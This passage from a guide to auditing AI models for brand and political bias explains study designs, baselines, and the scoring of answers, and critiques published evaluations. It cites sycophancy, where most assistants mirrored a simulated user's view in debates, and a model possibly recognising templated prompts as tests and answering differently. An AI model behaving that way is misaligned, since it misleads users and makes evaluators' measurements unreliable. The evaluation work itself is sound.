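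Statistical methods can reduce the number of runs. PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a model's scores across many prompt templates by testing only a small share of the template-question combinations. It uses results from each template to improve the estimates for the others. Jack and colleagues report that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it covered 100 templates with about as many runs as testing two in full. The saving may be smaller in brand audits, because buyers' requests vary more in wording than benchmark templates do.

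### How often the preference keeps its sign

An average across wordings can hide some that reverse the preference, so the auditor should also report how many wordings favour each brand. The table gives invented results for a forced choice between brands A and B, with each brand listed first in half of the runs.

| Wording | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Which one should I buy? | 68% |
| Which one would you recommend? | 64% |
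| Which is the better choice? | 61% |
| Help me pick one of these. | 57% |
| I can't decide between these. Which one? | 66% |
| Just tell me which one to get. | 44% |

Brand A's average share is 60%, 10 points above an even split, and five of the six wordings favour A. Treating the six as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 69% for the average share. Counting the wordings that favour A gives weaker evidence because it ignores the size of each preference. If each wording were equally likely to favour either brand, at least five of six would favour the same brand 22% of the time. With 20 wordings, at least 15 would do so only about 4% of the time.

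Chance can also cause a change of sign. Suppose A's true share is 52% under every wording and the auditor runs each wording 50 times. B will come out ahead in about a third of the wordings, although none of them reverses the preference. The auditor therefore needs to report the number of runs and a confidence interval for each wording alongside the count.

"Just tell me which one to get" is the wording in the table to retest, because an even split could easily produce a 44% share by chance in 50 runs. If the share is still 44% in 1,000 new runs, the reversal is almost certainly real, and a claim that the model favours A needs to mention this exception.

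## Personas, languages and countries

Unlike a cosmetic rewording, a description of the buyer usually changes what the buyer needs. A good adviser would recommend different accounting software to a finance manager in Germany and a shop owner in Leeds, so a change in the model's recommendations is not in itself a bias.

### How the gap between two brands changes

When an audit swaps brand names, it is useful to check whether the gap between the two brands persists, shrinks or reverses from one user to another. For example, an auditor might ask a model to choose between two laptops with the same price and specifications, listing each brand first in half of the runs. Some prompts begin "I'm a finance manager in Germany" and others "I'm a shopper in Britain". The results below are invented.

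| Persona | Share of brand A | Share of brand B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| German finance manager | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| British shopper | 45% | 55% | −10 points |

The gap reverses in the British shopper's runs. It would have shrunk if brand A had won 55% of those runs, and persisted if A had won about 70%.

The reversal is good advice if brand B has repair centres in Britain but none in Germany. It is harder to defend if both companies offer the same service in both countries. A gap that persists can also be a fault, for example if the model keeps recommending brand A in a country where nobody sells it. The auditor should therefore write down before the test which brand suits which user, and why. The auditor can then test the reason by adding a sentence to the prompt, as with the recalled vacuum cleaner. If the two users get similar results once the prompt says both brands have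 repair centres in both countries, service probably explains the reversal.

### An audit with ten personas

Jack, Lehman and colleagues, who also tested reworded shopping requests, tested personas in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026). They put one of ten descriptions, such as a solo founder in the United States or a small-business owner in London, before each request and ran each combination ten times. GPT-5.4 mini received eight requests at each of two levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four, for a total of 2,000 runs.

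The table shows the Jaccard similarity between lists of recommended brands.

| Model and effort | Same persona | Different personas | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

The fall was largest for Claude. This is weak evidence that Claude responds more to personas than GPT-5.4 mini does, because there were only four requests and Claude's interval overlaps that of GPT-5.4 mini at high effort.

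A more serious problem is that the two columns of similarities come from samples of different sizes. For the same persona, Jack and colleagues split the ten runs in half and compared all the brands from each half. For different personas, they compared all the brands from one persona's ten runs with all the brands from another's. Larger samples contain more brands, which can change the similarity even if the persona has no effect.

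Using more runs per set can raise or lower the similarity. If a model draws on ten brands and each appears in 30% of runs, two sets of five runs have a similarity of about 0.71 and two sets of ten runs about 0.95. If four brands always appear and 50 others each appear in 2% of runs, the similarity falls from about 0.34 with five runs per set to about 0.28 with ten. The true effect of the personas could so be larger or smaller than the published one. Comparing five runs of one persona with five runs of another would have avoided the problem.

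Jack and colleagues also sorted the brands by prominence and calculated a swap rate for each tier. The swap rate is 1 minus the similarity between lists for different personas. Market leaders such as Salesforce had swap rates of 0.20 to 0.29. For mid-market brands, the rate was 0.39 with Claude and 0.67 to 0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. At 0.75, two lists of five mid-market brands would have two in common.

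These rates have no same-persona baseline because the samples were too small to give a stable one for each tier. A market leader appears in most answers regardless of persona, but a mid-market brand may appear in one run and not in another run of the same prompt, so part of the high mid-market rate is probably chance. The personas also differed in how consistent their own lists were. Similarity between the two halves of a persona's runs was 0.65 for an American e-commerce operator but only 0.27 for the German finance manager, whose lists would therefore have had little overlap with any other persona's.

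Some of the changes look like good advice. Prompts from British users brought up the regional supplier BrightPay, and prompts from German users brought up lexoffice. Jack and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the persona could be a failure too, and that they had no independent standard for deciding which changes were appropriate. Each persona also combined several attributes, such as job, company size and country, so the audit can't show which attribute changed the list. An auditor could test the effect of country by changing a finance manager's country from Germany to Britain and keeping everything else the same.

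The paper advises companies to write separate marketing content for each type of buyer. This advice suits the business of the authors' employer, Unusual. The size of the mid-market effect in particular needs independent confirmation.

### ChoiceEval's nine user groups

Rienecker and colleagues' audit method, ChoiceEval, uses questions that reflect the concerns of different kinds of users, without describing the user. Eight of its nine user groups are defined by an interest in quality, low prices, new technology, health, ethics and the environment, convenience, experiences and lifestyle, or cultural influences, and the ninth by level of expertise. *Are They Playing Favourites?*, an earlier version of the study by Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, covered 20 topics, including universities, governments and public healthcare. For universities, the health group became students looking for wellness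 services, with the question "Which universities have initiatives for stress management?"

The later version covers ten topics: hotel chains, running shoes, electric cars, laptops, smartphones, telecommunication services, travel destinations, universities, cities for a weekend getaway and wine-producing countries. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each group and topic, or 2,070 in total, and the researchers checked them. In March 2025, they asked the questions in English from Sweden, using a new chat for each one. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now old. The researchers kept the top five recommendations from each answer and counted how often each model's most frequent choice was among them.

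| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 100% |
| Running shoes | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 85.9% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Weekend getaway cities | Asheville, 30.6% | Portland, 28.0% | Paris, 51.2% |

The favourite appeared in an average of 71.2% of lists for Gemini, 75.9% for GPT and 70.3% for DeepSeek across all ten topics. Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the preferences persist across user groups and that the models adapt little to context.

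The study gives good evidence that brand preferences persist, but weaker evidence that they don't adapt to the user, because the count ignores a brand's place in the list. For laptops, the overall rankings from five repetitions of the questions correlated at 0.952 or higher. The totals over 207 questions are therefore repeatable, but a student and an engineer could still receive different advice. Each group also had its own questions, so no two prompts differ only in the user.

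### American companies, cities and universities

Rienecker and colleagues then counted how many recommendations went to the United States, Europe and Asia on the eight topics where each company, university or city has a home region. For each user group they calculated

log[ (n_US + 0.5) / (n_Europe + 0.5) ]

where n is the number of places in the top-five lists, and did the same for Asia. The 0.5 prevents division by zero. Averaging over the nine groups and converting back from logarithms gives the ratios below. A ratio of 3 means that American names appeared about three times as often.

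| Topic | GPT, US to Europe | GPT, US to Asia | DeepSeek, US to Europe | DeepSeek, US to Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Laptops | 143 | 2.1 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 143 | 13 | 140 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 5.5 | 15 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

GPT recommended American names significantly more often than European ones on all eight topics and more often than Asian ones on seven. Gemini's results were similar. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured the United States less overall and recommended European cities more often than American ones. But it favoured American running shoes over Asian ones, and American universities over European ones, more strongly than GPT did, so a model's country of origin can't fully explain its preferences.

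The paper's tables contradict its claim that the ratios for Gemini and GPT approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison. Only 17 of the 32 ratios reach 7, and for smartphones both models recommended Asian brands slightly more often than American ones.

The largest ratios are also imprecise. The formula gives a ratio of 143 for 71 American recommendations and no European ones. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 to each count would have reduced it to 72.

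### Choosing a baseline

ChoiceEval uses a statistical test of whether two regions receive equal numbers of recommendations. For laptops, that would be a fair baseline only if Europe had as many suitable makers as the United States. No European company sells laptops on the scale of Dell or HP, so the ratio of 143 mostly reflects the industry.

An auditor who claims that a model over-represents a brand or country has to say what share that brand or country should have received. Suppose American brands fill 60% of the places in a model's lists for some product. Whether that is too many depends on the baseline, as these invented figures show.

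| Baseline | American share it implies | Verdict | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for three regions | 33% | 27 points too high | Each region offers equally many suitable products |
| World market share | 40% | 20 points too high | The user resembles the average buyer worldwide |
| Market share in the United States | 65% | 5 points too low | The user lives in the United States |
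| Share of the top-rated products | 50% | 10 points too high | The reviewers value what the user values |

Market share also favors products that have already succeeded, so a model whose recommendations matched it exactly would rarely recommend a good new one. Ratings avoid this problem only if reviewers have tested the new product.

Rienecker and colleagues compared some of the models' recommendations with outside rankings. Four of the ten largest footwear companies were American, three European and three Asian, while the models mostly recommended American running shoes. But this comparison counts companies rather than sales, and the source ranks footwear companies in general, not just makers of running shoes. In the QS World University Rankings for 2025, five of the top ten universities were European, four American and one Asian, while the models' own top tens were mostly American. This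 is better evidence, although it depends on one ranking's definition of quality, and many of the questions were about particular needs such as stress management.

For weekend getaways, the ten cities Gemini named most often were all American, as were nine of GPT's. Rienecker and colleagues contrast these with the ten cities that attract the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia. Few people fly to another continent for a weekend, so cities within a few hours of the user would be a better baseline. By that standard, American cities are bad advice for someone in Sweden, but the questions didn't mention Sweden, and the study doesn't show whether the models received the user's location.

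The auditor also has to compare a brand's share of sales with its share of all the places in the model's lists, not with the percentage of lists that include it. Tesla appeared in 92.2% of GPT's lists for electric cars, but it took only one of the five places in each, so its share of places was about 18%.

A forced choice between identical products avoids most of these difficulties because an even split is a natural baseline. Comparing how the model treats two users can reveal a difference without an outside figure, but judging which treatment is right requires one.

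### Language, stated country and inferred location

A model can receive information about a user's country from the language of the prompt, from a statement such as "I live in Austria", or from the account and network. These sources often agree in everyday use, so an auditor who changes all of them at once can't tell which one changed the answer.

Language can have a very large effect on which brands models recommend. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026) compared answers in English with answers in each brand's home language for 65 brands from countries where English is not the main language. Switching to the home language raised the recommendation share of local and regional leaders by 80 percentage points, so their average share in English was at most 20%. The share of global brands rose by 15 points. Switching language had much less effect on how favourably the models described the brands.

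Recommending a Finnish bank to someone who asks in Finnish may be good advice, since most people who do so live in Finland and would be better served by a Finnish bank than by one in Ohio. The result is more troubling for a Finn who asks in English and isn't told about the Finnish bank. To separate the effect of language from that of country, the auditor can test each language with each country, as in the following example, which again uses invented figures.

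| | "I live in Finland" | No country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Finnish | 90% name the Finnish bank | 88% |
| Asked in English | 85% | 10% |

In this example, the language mattered mainly because it indicated the country. If the share in English had stayed at 10% after the user mentioned Finland, the model would have been leaving out relevant options for English speakers. The comparison requires equivalent translations and a scoring method that recognises brand names equally well in both languages.

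The network address can also be a separate condition. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) treats network address and query language as separable factors in a generative search service. The table shows what an auditor can vary through the consumer app and through an API, the interface developers use to send prompts from their own software.

| Condition | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
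| Language of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Country stated in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Location supplied as a setting | OpenAI's web search yes, Gemini no | Depends on the app |
| Network address | Yes, but it may have no effect | Yes, through a proxy server |
| Past chats and saved memories | Only by adding imitations to the prompt | Yes, with suitable accounts |

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) report the difference between OpenAI and Gemini shown in the third row. They set OpenAI's location to Amsterdam, but for Gemini they had to rely on the address they sent the request from.

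### How API answers differ from the app's

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 shopping questions from real users to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites. Less than a third of a second after capturing each answer, they sent the same question to the corresponding API. They repeated this three times in September 2026. The table shows the average overlap between the websites cited in two answers to the same question.

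| Pair of answers | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| App and app | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API and API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| App and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

An app answer and an API answer shared about half as many sources as two app answers did, so chance can't explain the whole difference. ChatGPT's app also cited more technology magazines and its API cited more manufacturers, which could affect which products each one recommends. The study doesn't report how much the recommended products differed. It also relied on a guess about which model the ChatGPT website was using, so some of the difference in sources could come from comparing different models.

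Chatbot apps and APIs also give different results for reasons other than web search. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, through both the API and the app, with memory off. They disabled search where they could and told Gemini not to use it. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The order of the models also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

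Apps add hidden instructions to each conversation, and Wang and colleagues tried to imitate them with publicly circulated versions. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average accuracy gap between the two, whichever was more accurate, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature didn't help either. These benchmarks don't involve brands, but they show that an auditor can't make an API match the app by adjusting the available settings.

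Both studies excluded users' histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, included them by asking 800 people to paste questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to name five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of answers in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The comparison also changed the app and the user's history together, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to either. Simulated user profiles made the API's answers even more varied than those real users received, so such profiles are not yet a reliable substitute for real users.

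AdLift and Tesseract's marketing study, *LLM Brand Consistency Research*, seems to contradict this. It compared more than 1,530 pairs of logged-in and logged-out answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found an average overlap of 90.4%. But it divided the number of shared brands by the length of the shorter list, so the overlap is 100% whenever the longer list contains every brand in the shorter one. The study had no baseline of repeated answers and doesn't describe the accounts' histories. A new account with no past chats would provide little information for personalising answers.

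None of these studies ran a name swap in both the API and the app, so nobody has shown whether a gap between two brands in the API also appears in the app. It might, even if the two produce different lists. An auditor can check by running the full test through the API and repeating a random sample of the pairs in the app, with the same personas and languages. If brand A leads by 20 points in the API and by 5 in the app, the audit should report both figures and base claims about ordinary users only on the app figure.

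## Audits of topics and viewpoints

An auditor who swaps two brand names can give both products the same specifications, but political positions have no specifications to match. If a model writes a better essay for raising the minimum wage than for cutting it, the model may favour raising it, or that position may be easier to argue.

Mirrored requests can differ in factual support. For example, there is far more evidence that vaccines are safe than that they are dangerous. They can also differ in sensitivity. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-5.5 writing a long critique of Christianity but declining to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offering a narrower critique instead. The model may have applied this apparent double standard because it treated the request about Islam as more likely to come from someone who wanted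 to harass a minority.

Asking a model to argue for a proposition rather than against it can affect an audit's results. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told nine models to argue for a given stance on 112 debate propositions, then asked the same model, in a new call, to identify the stance from the text. GPT-4.1 recovered the assigned stance 60% of the time when it was "agree" and only 17% when it was "disagree". Some of the mismatches probably arose when the model identified the stance rather than when it wrote the argument. To separate a political preference from this effect, an auditor can phrase each proposition both ways, so that supporters of a higher fuel tax agree with "We should raise fuel tax" and disagree with "We should not raise fuel tax".

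### Three designs for topics

The first design sends mirrored requests from opposing sides:

> Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should go up.

> Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should go down.

An audit can ask a model to write an essay for each side of an issue. The model has helped one side more if one essay has better evidence or more caveats, or if the model refuses to write one of them. The comparison doesn't show which side the model would take if the user hadn't specified one.

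A second design puts many issues into one writing template:

> Write a blog about AI regulation.

The auditor replaces "AI regulation" in the prompt with other issues and records whether each blog post is positive, neutral or negative. If most of the posts about AI regulation oppose it, the model has a default stance on that issue. But a positive post about recycling and a neutral one about abortion don't show unequal treatment, because the two issues differ in substance as well as name.

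The auditor can also ask the model to choose between two topics:

> I have room for one more topic in my politics course, gun control or immigration. Which should I add? Answer with one topic.

With the order balanced, a difference shows which topic the model prioritises, but not which side of either debate it favours. Phan and colleagues used a related method, developed by Mazeika and colleagues, in which the model chooses between outcomes for different groups of people. The choices of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, implied a lower value for the lives of every non-white group tested than for the lives of white people.

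### Why forced and open answers can differ

Early audits of models' political views mostly used multiple-choice surveys such as the Political Compass Test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) challenged this approach. According to *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper found that models often express different stances in such constrained formats than in realistic open answers.

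One likely reason is that a forced choice removes answers a model would otherwise give. A model asked whether it agrees that the minimum wage should go up can't reply that it depends on local wages. As with brands, a slight lean towards "agree" can then decide every answer and look like a firm view. If the model could answer freely, it might set out both sides and show almost no lean.

A model's open-ended answer to one question can differ from what it says in a longer conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared direct questions with debates in which a simulated user argued a position. Most models that seemed to hold a view under direct questioning began to mirror the user in the debates. Only two of the 13 assistants, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, kept their positions.

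### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests. The pairs cover 150 topics from US politics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three criteria:

- Even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides.
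- Opposing perspectives, meaning counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty in a response.
- Refusals, meaning failure to engage with the request.

For even-handedness, the grader could answer that response A was better, that response B was better, or that the two were similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counted a pair as passing if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%.

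| Model | Pairs that passed | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

A system prompt is a set of instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with a system prompt, although Gemini scored highest of all the models without one.

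The pass rate doesn't show which side a model favors. At 95%, about 68 pairs fail, and the rate is the same whether the left gets the better response in all 68 or in half of them. An audit should also report how often each side got the better response.

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet and corrected it eleven days later, which moved Sonnet from below Llama to above Grok. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Both measures average over the two sides, so a model that adds caveats only to conservative essays could get the same score as one that adds them equally to essays on both sides.

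Anthropic lists several other limits. The test covers mostly US politics and single responses to short prompts, and it gives every topic equal weight regardless of its importance to voters. Another grader might give different scores, and results can vary between runs. The models are old now, but Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar scores for newer ones (95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

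A stricter definition of even-handedness produces much lower scores. Phan and colleagues gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had a judge look for 38 rhetorical techniques that might favour one of them. Among existing models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest for consistent rhetoric, at 47.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the models, pairs and grading scales all differ. Anthropic warns that a test with more dimensions will find fewer models even-handed. Obama and Reagan also had different records in office, so some differences in tone could be accurate.

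Phan and colleagues' second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", has a misleading name because it measures average helpfulness rather than consistency. The judge grades each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. If those grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

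### IssueBench

Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from 1.77 million opening prompts in real conversations with chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral version, such as "capitalism", a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining them all gives

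212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

Röttger and colleagues tested models with 1,000 of the templates, which produced 636,000 prompts. The first version of the paper, in 2025, covered eight models, and the final version, published in April 2026, added DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. The team collected all the responses between November 2024 and July 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

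Another language model classified each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one class. The table shows on how many issues GPT-4o mini had each clear stance, after merging "only" with "mostly".

| Version of the issue | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Refusal | No clear stance |
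|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67 | 69 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| "Being good" | 167 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| "Being bad" | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

Every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the neutrally framed issues, counting consistent neutrality as a clear stance. GPT-4o mini took a side on 111 of the 212 issues (52%). Of the 212, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, where most people would want a negative stance. Excluding those, the model still took a side on at least 86 issues without being asked to.

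When the prompt specified a side, the models usually complied but often mentioned the opposing view. The more positive their default stance on an issue, the less often they wrote a purely negative text about it on request (correlation of −0.58 across issues). The default stance can therefore also affect the results of a mirrored test.

The ten models had very similar stances. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, both from Chinese companies, were less critical than the others.

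Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share opposed from the share in favour, giving a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters. But the models clearly opposed the death penalty (−0.51 to −0.47), while Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04). The website's users chose to take part and may not represent all voters, and another 20 issues could give a different result.

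The wording of the issues may have influenced the model's stances. GPT-4o mini was most consistently positive about phrases such as "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which already sound like good things. It was most consistently neutral about phrases such as "the ethics of abortion", which suggest a discussion of both sides. The phrase "abortion rights" might have produced a different result.

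In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested two models on three policy issues and three international conflicts, using both templates and complete prompts written by Claude Opus 4.8. When the user's stance was neutral, the templates overstated how far the models leaned in the direction suggested by the inserted phrase. Human reviewers found the templates less realistic than the complete prompts, which they rated about as realistic as prompts from real users. Other models detected the templates more easily than people did, so a model might recognise a template as a test and answer it differently, though Chalkidis did not test whether this happens.

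### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different design, with about 500 questions on 100 topics and five versions per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

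OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each response from 0 to 1 for bias instead of comparing two responses. It penalises the model for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or refusing to engage without good reason.

The two companies' tests can therefore give different results for the same model. A model that flatters liberals and conservatives equally could pass Anthropic's test, because both sides receive similar help, but it would do badly on OpenAI's. A model with a mild bias in every response could get a low average bias score on OpenAI's test even if the bias always favoured the same party.

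OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The liberal and conservative questions aren't exact counterparts. The liberal border question mentions dying children and the conservative one proposes using the army, so their effects may differ for reasons other than political direction.

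OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It points out that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. OpenAI left web search out of the test, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT favours certain news sources.

### Whether equal treatment is the right standard

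Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for one arguing that they don't. Anthropic's grading criteria call for similar strength of evidence in both. Large studies have found no link, so a model could meet those criteria only by inventing evidence for the first essay or withholding it from the second. The test would then reward the model for misleading its users, which is the best argument against equal treatment as a general standard.

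A broader version of the argument concerns models' apparent lean to the left. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes Hagendorff's objection that researchers who call this lean a problem are arguing against alignment, the effort to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that models trained to be truthful tend to lean left. This finding only weakly supports Hagendorff's view, because a left lean that appears after training for truthfulness doesn't show that left-wing positions on abortion or taxes are true. What counts as harmless is also partly a political question.

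The best argument for equal treatment is that otherwise somebody, in practice the company that trains the model, would have to decide which side is right. If the company judged a disputed question wrongly, its model would repeat the mistake to millions of people. Evidence also rarely settles a political question by itself. Economists could agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still disagree about whether the higher pay was worth it. And a user who asks for the best case for a view may want to understand or rebut it, so helping them does not mean endorsing the view.

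Phan and colleagues defend equal treatment by arguing that bias lies in inconsistency rather than in having opinions. They point out that a person who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. But consistent standards can produce unequal results, as when a fair judge applies the same rules to both parties and rules against one of them. Mirrored requests can therefore reveal a double standard only if the two sides have similarly strong cases, or if the auditor accounts for the difference in strength.

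Both companies' principles already allow exceptions to balanced treatment. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Someone still has to decide which questions meet these conditions. Anthropic's overall score doesn't separate those questions from the rest, so it could reward the worse answer on pairs where the evidence is lopsided.

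An auditor can make this decision more transparent by asking reviewers with different politics to sort the pairs before the test. If the reviewers agree that both sides of a pair have similar evidence or that the dispute is about values, unequal help is good evidence of bias. If they agree that one side is factually wrong, the auditor should grade accuracy instead. The auditor can report the remaining pairs separately.

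*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses an outside standard that doesn't require equal treatment. It compares how a model changes users' views with how people's views changed in deliberative polls, where they discussed 65 policy proposals in small groups. A model could move users towards one side and still do well if discussion moved people the same way. The standard depends on the discussions having been fair, and it covers only proposals that such polls have included.

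Some audits avoid the dispute by keeping the facts the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries in legally equivalent scenarios and compares the results with those for control pairs. All seven models treated the main pairs less evenly than the control pairs. In domestic politics, an auditor could change only the party behind a bill:

> A Republican senator has proposed paying half of every worker's training costs, up to $2,000 a year. Is this a good idea?

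If the model is more favourable to the same proposal when the senator is a Democrat, the quality of the proposal can't explain the difference. As with a brand name, the model could still infer other details from the party, such as how the senator would fund the proposal, so both versions should state the source of funding.

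## Turning free-text answers into data

Answers to a forced-choice prompt that ends with "Answer with one name" are easy to score. To score an open recommendation, the auditor has to find the brand names in the text, merge different names for the same brand, decide which brands the answer recommends, and deal with answers that recommend nothing. An error at any of these steps can look like a preference if it affects one brand more than another.

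### One answer under two coding rules

Suppose a user asks for headphones for a noisy commute, and the model gives this invented answer:

> I'd go with the Sony WH-1000XM6. The Bose QuietComfort Ultra is just as good if comfort matters more to you. AirPods Max make sense only if you have an iPhone, and I'd skip the Beats Studio Pro.

One auditor counts every brand that the answer suggests to at least some buyers, and another counts only the model's first choice.

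| Brand | Suggested to some buyers | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | Yes | Yes |
| Bose | Yes | No |
| Apple | Yes | No |
| Beats | No | No |

If every answer were like this one, Sony and Bose would tie under the first rule, but Sony would lead by 100 percentage points under the second. Both rules are reasonable, since the first measures which brands reach a buyer's shortlist and the second measures which one a buyer in a hurry would probably choose.

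Apple owns Beats, so if an answer recommends one over the other, an auditor who counts companies would have to record Apple as both recommended and rejected. In a name swap, it is better to record the two brands separately, because the test is about the name in the prompt, not the brand's owner.

Some published "recommendation" figures count every mention, so they would count Beats here. *The Language Blind Spot* defines recommendation share as the proportion of answers that name the brand, so its 80-point rise for local brands in their home language is a rise in mentions. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) separates brands that an answer mentions from those it recommends. It also records whether a missing brand had appeared in the model's search results, which shows whether the brand was lost during the search or when the model wrote its answer.

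The result can also depend on how much of the answer the auditor reads. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compared the product names in the opening recommendation with those in the complete answer, using 8,400 answers to software requests, and found signs that this choice affects the results. Reading the complete answer has its own difficulty, since a model can recommend a product at the start and retract it later.

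### Fixed dictionaries

The simplest way to find brands is to search each answer for a fixed list of names. This gives the same result every time, but the program only matches letters, so it can count text that doesn't refer to the company. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) searched for 50 brands in answers to 250 questions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The first version of its program looked for the accounting firm EY without requiring a whole word, so it also found "ey" in "they", "key" and "journey".

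After Żatuchin corrected the program, the number of answers counted as naming EY fell from 2,912 to 437. EY had appeared to lead the consulting industry with an average share of 95.5%. Its corrected share was 58.8%, which ranked sixth out of ten, and Deloitte led with 74.9%.

The new program matches only whole words, and for some names it also checks capital letters or the surrounding text. Two language models then checked a sample of its work. They judged all 300 matches they reviewed to be correct, and the program had found 278 of the 282 brand mentions in the sample (98.6%). All four misses were mentions of Amazon, in answers that said "AWS" without "Amazon". Żatuchin decided not to add "AWS" to the list, because an answer that suggests Amazon's cloud service is not recommending its shop.

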